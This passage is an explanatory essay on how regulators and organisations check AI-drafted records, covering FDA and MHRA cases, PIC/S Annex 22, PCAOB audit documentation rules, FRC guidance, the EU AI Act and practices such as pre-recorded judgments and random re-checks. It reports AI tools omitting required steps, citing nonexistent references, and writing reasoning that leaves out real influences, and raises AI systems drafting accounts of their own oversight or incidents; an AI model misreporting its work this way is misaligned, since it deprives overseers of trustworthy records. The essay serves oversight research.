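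The FDA found a more basic problem at a small maker of homeopathic products in Michigan. According to the agency's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, and failed to review them. Inspectors also found that it had sold products without first validating its manufacturing process. The owner replied that she hadn't known the law required validation, because the AI agent never told her.

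If the agent's procedures also left out validation, an employee who compared the firm's work with its procedures would have found no discrepancy. The FDA's remedy is to have an authorized person in the firm's quality unit review and clear anything an AI agent produces. That review would catch such an omission only if the reviewer already knew that validation was required. This owner could have read every page carefully and still not noticed that it was missing.

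AI-drafted documents can also take up reviewers' time. When UK inspectors find a problem at a drug company, the company must explain in writing how it will fix the problem. In *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses* (2026), the UK medicines regulator (MHRA) describes one response of more than 90 pages that didn't address the problems. Another, about a serious risk to patients, was AI-generated and cited references that don't exist. Reviewing and answering it took over 20 hours instead of about four. The MHRA may now reject an overly long response and treat the company as a higher priority for inspection.

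European regulators have proposed stricter rules in *Annex 22*, a draft published by PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates. Under the draft, drug makers should not use large language models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Drafting batch records would probably count as critical. For less critical work, a qualified person should make sure the output is suitable.

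The draft also accounts for failures in human review. If a company tests an AI model less thoroughly because a person will check its output, it should monitor that person's performance, as it would any other manual process, and keep records of the checking. Few of the clinics, councils and police departments that use drafting tools seem to do this. The draft doesn't specify who writes the records of the checking, though its restriction on language models would arguably rule out an AI author.

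The draft is not in force. The consultation closed in October 2025, and IntuitionLabs (2026) reported in August that no final text had replaced the draft. According to Scilife, the European Medicines Agency aims to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. Until a revision takes effect, Annex 11, the EU's 2011 annex on computer systems, still applies. The final text may be milder than the draft. GMP Publishing reports that many of those consulted opposed banning particular technologies.

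### Working papers for a stranger

Auditors keep working papers, which record how they checked a company's accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of US public companies. The version of its standard *AS 1215* that takes effect on December 15, 2026 requires that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job be able to understand from the papers what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The papers must also identify who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

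A language model could write a paper that reads well to this imaginary stranger even if nobody had done the work. Some of the standard's more routine rules are better at exposing missing work. For example, an auditor who inspects invoices must identify which ones, such as every 40th invoice starting with number 452. A reviewer can then pull invoice 492 and repeat the check. If the model made up the test, the invoice may not match the paper, or may not exist.

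Auditors must also keep any information they find that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant issue, and document disagreements within the team. An AI summary could easily omit this material. For example, a tool that condenses the notes of four meetings into a memo on why a large loan is likely to be repaid may leave out a junior auditor's doubts about the collateral, and someone reading only the memo would have no reason to look for them.

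The standard also limits the use of explanations given afterwards. If the papers don't show that someone performed a procedure, the auditor needs other persuasive evidence. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but isn't enough by itself. This would be a good rule for an AI agent's account of its own actions, such as the confession the PocketOS agent wrote.

Firms must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing their report and keep it for seven years. After the 14 days they can't delete anything, and every addition needs a date, a name and a reason. These rules don't require firms to keep an AI tool's first draft if the team replaced it before the deadline.

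US regulators have written little about AI-drafted papers. In the PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024), some firms said that staff could use AI for first drafts of memos, that the user remained responsible for the work, and that supervisors should review it as diligently as any other. The PCAOB's amendments on technology-assisted analysis don't specifically cover AI, according to CalCPA, an accountants' association. PCAOB staff also published an account of their 2025 conversations with more than 250 audit committee chairs, which King & Spalding describes in *PCAOB Staff Issues Spotlight on 2025 Conversations with Audit Committee Chairs* (2026). According to Fieldguide, the account raised the risks that auditors will become complacent and that new ones won't learn to challenge AI. The American Institute of CPAs, a professional body, issued guidance in October 2026 warning that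 AI can distort evidence and auditors' judgments (Bacudo, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, 2026).

*AI in audit* (2025), from the UK's Financial Reporting Council, distinguishes AI that performs audit procedures from other tools, such as those that draft working papers. If a team uses AI to find suspicious accounting entries, its audit file should normally describe the tool and the data or prompts the team gave it. If the team uses AI to write up the work, it may not have to record that use unless an experienced auditor would need to know about it to understand the basis for the audit report or a significant matter.

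The FRC wants auditors to spend their time on better audits rather than on paperwork. That is reasonable when a tool tidies up a list of invoices. But a working paper might also explain why the auditor believed a manager's optimistic forecast. An inspector checking whether the auditor questioned the forecast would care a lot about who wrote that explanation, and the paper might not show that a tool wrote it.

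In March 2026 the FRC published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, which it described as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The guidance lists omissions among the faults to expect and warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. It suggests that a reviewer may need to form an independent view and compare the tool's output with it, but does not specify whether to form that view before reading the output.

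In one example, an imaginary firm uses AI to summarize a company's board minutes but still requires the auditor to read them. The summary helps the auditor decide where to read closely and may reveal a pattern across several meetings. The firm considers whether a more complex tool would let auditors skip the minutes, but decides this is too uncertain with current models.

The FRC also suggests that a tool could show the chain of thought that led to a result, to keep auditors from misinterpreting it. This suggestion is weaker because models often leave real influences out of their written reasoning, as the experiments with planted hints found. Auditors would do better to rely on references to source documents, which the FRC also suggests.

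### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Coding agents and many drafting tools probably fall outside this group. The Act calls whoever develops a system, or has it developed, the *provider*, and whoever uses it in their work the *deployer*.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
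|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls, usually for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its use, and keep the logs it controls, usually for at least six months |
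| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 if someone died |

The first four duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and from August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026).

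Article 73's reporting duty appears to have applied since August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in the ninth chapter. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are postponed, so it will probably have little practical effect until December 2027.

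Six months is also short compared with the seven years for audit papers. Suppose a job applicant learns three years after applying that a company's AI system had ranked her last. The log may be gone, while the company still has a memo saying that a recruiter considered her application carefully. Other laws may require companies to keep logs longer, and data protection law may require them to delete them sooner.

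None of the five articles restricts who may write an account of human oversight, and for most systems they don't require a case-by-case account. Under Article 26, a company must assign people with the right training and authority to oversee its hiring system, but it could let that system draft the sentence "the recruiter reviewed the ranking and agreed".

The Act comes closest to such a requirement in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 12 requires the log to identify these people, so a later reviewer would know whom to question but not what they had looked at.

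Article 73 also doesn't prevent an AI system from drafting the report of its own incident. It does require the provider to investigate, and the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. Inspectors who doubt the provider's report may therefore still be able to test the system that failed. The report would be much harder to check if the provider had already fixed the system.

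### Recording a judgment before seeing the draft

An organization can get better evidence of a signer's own reasoning by having her record her judgment before she sees the AI's draft. A doctor might type "probably a strained muscle, clot unlikely, no leg swelling". The software would timestamp and lock the entry before showing her the AI scribe's note. If a court later asked whether she had considered a clot, it could rely on her entry, whatever the scribe wrote. This is similar to having a police officer record her account of an incident before she watches the video.

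A hospital could also use the first entries to measure how much AI influences its doctors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors are right in 80 of 100 cases at first and in 86 after seeing the AI's opinion. The entries might show that the AI led them to correct ten mistakes and abandon four right answers. Without the first entries, the hospital would know only that the doctors ended up right in 86 cases, and couldn't tell that they had abandoned four right answers.

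It is less clear that the practice makes people more accurate. In a 2021 experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs meant to make people think harder about an AI system's advice, including one that asked for a decision first. Among the 199 participants, the designs as a group reduced how often people accepted wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

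In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the effect of having people answer before they see the AI's answer. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from AI, and some had to give a provisional answer first. Those radiologists agreed with the AI less often than the others, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They also found the AI less useful, but they didn't take longer.

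Giving a first answer can make people stubborn as well as independent. When a doctor and the AI disagree, sticking to her answer helps patients if she is right more often than the AI, but harms them if the AI is right more often.

The trade-off looks different with stronger models. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomized trial, Selin Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians work through diagnostic cases with an AI system. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%. Today's models are stronger still, so a rule that makes doctors resist them could lower accuracy somewhat.

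All three experiments were about decisions, and people checking a drafted note may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that the best reason to have the signer record a judgment before seeing the draft is to leave evidence for a later reviewer. An organization could keep the entry for that purpose and encourage her to change her mind freely once she sees the draft.

The time these entries take depends on how often people have to make them. At 30 seconds a patient, a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend ten minutes on them. That is most of the 13 minutes per eight-hour day that scribes saved in the study Raka and colleagues cited. Requiring the entries only for puzzling or dangerous cases, and perhaps for trainees, seems more sensible.

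The practice could also become a formality. Busy doctors may paste the same line into every entry, or wait to think until they have seen the draft. The software might offer to fill in the first box, which would defeat the purpose. A hospital could watch for this by counting identical entries and checking how often doctors change their minds. If they never do, the first entries are probably too vague to conflict with the AI's draft.

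### Labels, signatures and random checks

A disclosure label takes little effort to add and can help a later reviewer decide where to look. The MHRA invites drug companies to state at the start of a response that they used AI, identify the sections it helped with and confirm that a person verified them. Identifying the sections is more useful than labelling the whole document, because an inspector with only an hour can start with the AI-assisted ones.

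According to a notice on the web versions of both the FRC's guidance documents, an AI tool converted them from PDF files, nobody verified the result, and the PDF is the official version. In the 2026 guidance, one sentence breaks off after "risks to system" and starts again in different words. A reader who wonders whether something is missing can open the PDF. A label on a medical note is much less helpful if the clinic has deleted the recording, because the reader can't check the note against it.

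Labels stop being informative when people leave them off, as the Linux kernel's maintainers found, or when every document has one. The MHRA's offer to view disclosure favorably gives honest companies a reason to use labels, but also gives careless ones a reason to have their drafting tools add the standard sentence about human verification.

Attestations, in which the signer declares that she has checked the record, take just as little effort. They establish who is answerable. California's police officers and the kernel's contributors have to make them. But signing takes a few seconds whether or not the signer has read anything, so attestations probably become a formality fastest. The PCAOB anticipated this problem with paper checklists, and wrote in its explanation of the audit standard that auditors should support initialed steps with proper documentation in the working papers.

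A specific attestation, such as "I compared the medication list with the recording", is better than "I reviewed this note", which could mean almost anything. If nobody had opened the recording, an access log could show that the specific statement was false. Adding too many of these statements makes them less reliable, because a doctor with ten boxes to tick will soon tick all ten without reading them.

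To check whether signed records are right, someone picks a few at random and compares them with the source recording or documents. Of these practices, only random re-checks directly show how many errors, including omissions, the signers miss. Monitoring the human reviewer, as Annex 22 suggests, would need something similar.

Re-checking even a few records can catch someone who signs them without reading. Suppose a doctor approves 200 notes a month unread, and 5% contain a serious error, about the same share as in the Davis pilot's drafts. If a colleague re-checks four notes a month and spots every serious error, the chance of finding at least one is 19% in the first month and 91% over a year. At 20 minutes a note, this takes 80 minutes a month, which is a lot of time to spend checking one doctor, but a hospital could re-check fewer notes from doctors whose earlier re-checks went well.

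Even if 60 re-checks find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be almost 5%. The checker may also be no better than the signer at noticing what is missing from a note, so she should listen to the recording and list what the note ought to contain before she opens it.

Re-checks can become a formality too. The office may choose short, easy notes, announce the day in advance or skip the checks in busy months. If the checker approves everything, a manager can't tell whether the notes are excellent or the checker has stopped listening to the recordings. Planting an error in a note would help the manager find out, provided someone removes it before the note reaches a patient's file.
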